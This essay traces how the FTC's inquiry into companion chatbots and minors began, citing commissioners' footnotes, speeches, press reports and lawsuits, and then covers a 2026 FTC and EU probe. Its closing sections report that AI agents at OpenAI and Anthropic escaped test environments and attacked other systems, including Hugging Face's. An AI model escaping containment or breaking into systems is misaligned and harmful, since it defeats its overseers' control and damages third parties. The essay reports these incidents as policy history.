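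The FTC's own documents suggest a different history. The agency named no report, lawsuit or victim in its announcement, but two of the three commissioners, Mark Meador and Melissa Holyoak, published statements with footnotes (*Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, 2025; *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2025).

| Date | Event | Who cited it in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Meador, through a *New York Times* article |
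| 22 April 2025 | Holyoak says the FTC should study AI chatbots | Holyoak |
| 26 April 2025 | *The Wall Street Journal* reports on Meta's chatbots and minors | Both |
| 4 June 2025 | Holyoak asks for a formal study of companion chatbots | Holyoak |
| July 2025 | Common Sense Media's survey | Neither |
| August 2025 | CCDH's *Fake Friend* | Neither |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters discloses Meta's rulebook | Meador |
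| 26 August 2025 | The Raine family sues OpenAI | Meador |

Commissioners Meador and Holyoak both relied mainly on the press. Meador also cited *The Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* and the Raines' complaint, and Holyoak cited the *Post*. Neither mentioned the survey or the simulated-user test, the two pieces of evidence watchdogs had produced that summer.

Holyoak's earlier speeches are more revealing than the footnotes, because they show that none of the four summer events can have given her the idea of studying chatbots. In *Privacy Enforcement Priorities for the Digital Economy* (2025), a speech to privacy professionals on 22 April, she said the agency should study technologies that might affect children's privacy and safety, "such as AI chatbots". That was four days before the *Journal* article she later cited. On 4 June, in *Protecting Children and Teens in the Attention Economy*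 (2025), she asked for a study of companion chatbots under the same legal power that the agency used in September.

Earlier reports and cases may have. In June she cited the *Journal*'s article and press coverage of lawsuits from December 2024. She also cited two pieces of advocacy, Common Sense Media's recommendation that minors not use companion chatbots at all and a public declaration calling on Congress to act. She was speaking at an FTC workshop that also featured parents, child safety experts and two senators, one of whom had already brought up chatbots that morning. This looks much more like Protess and colleagues' coalition of officials, advocates and reporters than an agency responding to an angry public.

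The August events could still have affected the inquiry. One commissioner's proposal becomes an inquiry only if the agency votes for it, which it did 3–0. The leak and the Raine lawsuit may have won over a colleague, brought the date forward or helped decide which companies received orders. The inquiry's date doesn't show whether they did. The press had reported by 9 September that a study was coming, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Study AI Chatbot Risks to Children* (2025), so the staff had presumably begun work earlier, but how much earlier is not public.

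The agency's questions may not have come from the Meta leak. Holyoak wrote that the agency wanted to know how common sexually themed conversations between chatbots and minors were, but she had already raised sexual role-play in June, before the leak. The agency also asked how companies develop and approve their chatbot characters, a question that could have come from the leak or from the lawsuits against Character.AI.

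Footnotes can't settle the matter either. Officials cite sources that justify a decision, which may not be the ones that led them to it. A newspaper is a safer citation than a campaign group, especially for Republican officials, whose party had spent years attacking CCDH. Meador or his staff could have read *Fake Friend* and not cited it. Drafts of the orders would be better evidence. If a July 2025 draft already listed the same companies and questions, the August events mattered little, but if the staff began writing on 15 August, the leak probably mattered a great deal.

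Meador also wrote that Adam Raine's case was "not an outlier", because reports of chatbots worsening suicidal thoughts had increased as chatbots became more popular. He cited two press articles about other cases. They show that Raine's was not the only one, but not that such cases had become more common relative to the number of users. The inquiry might show whether they had, because the agency asked the companies how many people in each age group used companions and for how long, figures that no watchdog or newsroom has been able to get.

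### What the inquiry has produced

In its first 15 months the inquiry led to no public findings and no known enforcement action. In June 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex that the companies were cooperating and that data was arriving. He expected to publish a report "sometime next year". He said that such studies usually take about five years and that the agency had kept the list of companies short to make this one quicker.

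He has reason to hurry, because the products are changing. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended conversations for minors almost seven weeks after the orders, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. A 2027 report that relied mainly on data from 2025 would describe products that many teenagers no longer use.

Ferguson wants to finish the study before suing anyone. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he told MLex. He praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI but said federal regulators needed to understand a market first. The study should help the agency judge what consumers expect of a chatbot, and so whether a company's claims about it are false.

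He also hopes the report will give legislators firmer evidence than the anecdotes and prominent incidents that have dominated the debate. His own agency had started from much the same material, which was sensible because alarming cases justify demanding data, even though they can't replace it. But most of the state laws will take effect before the data is public.

### When the companies disclosed the problem

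In a second FTC inquiry, the central facts came from the companies. During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and attacked other computer systems. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) describes both disclosures. Officials then responded over several months:

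- In the summer the FTC opened an investigation of both companies and others, which it confirmed on 30 September.
- By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, as The Next Web wrote in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).
- In October the FTC also served subpoenas on the two companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).
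- On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month, according to Reuters.

Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the FTC was also preparing to ask for executives' testimony. That is more aggressive than Ferguson's earlier approach to companion chatbots, when he wanted to finish a study before considering any case.

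The companies reported these incidents themselves. A watchdog probably could not have discovered them, since outsiders can't see what an unreleased model does inside a company's test system. The companies' reports also meant that officials did not have to spend months arguing about whether the incidents had happened. They could start by asking why the incidents happened and what the companies had done to prevent them.

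The disclosures may not have been entirely voluntary. Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's software had broken into, could have made the break-in public itself. Laws in California and the EU also require developers to report some serious incidents. A company that discloses an incident itself can also choose when to do so and how to describe it. Everyone else depends on its account of what the agent did until a regulator obtains the records.

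The press still played a part. Most legislators and most of the public learned of the incidents from news coverage, and Euronews and Bloomberg, not the Commission, first reported what the Commission was asking and planning. But the reporters were passing on information that companies and officials already had, whereas in the Meta case they had revealed a document that the company wanted to keep private.

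The European Commission's new powers may also explain the timing in Europe. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power under the AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. A year earlier, the Commission could have done much less about the same disclosures. Some lawyers argue that the new powers don't apply, because the agents escaped during testing and the law has an exemption for research. If a court agreed, the Commission could lose the case even though the companies had admitted the facts.
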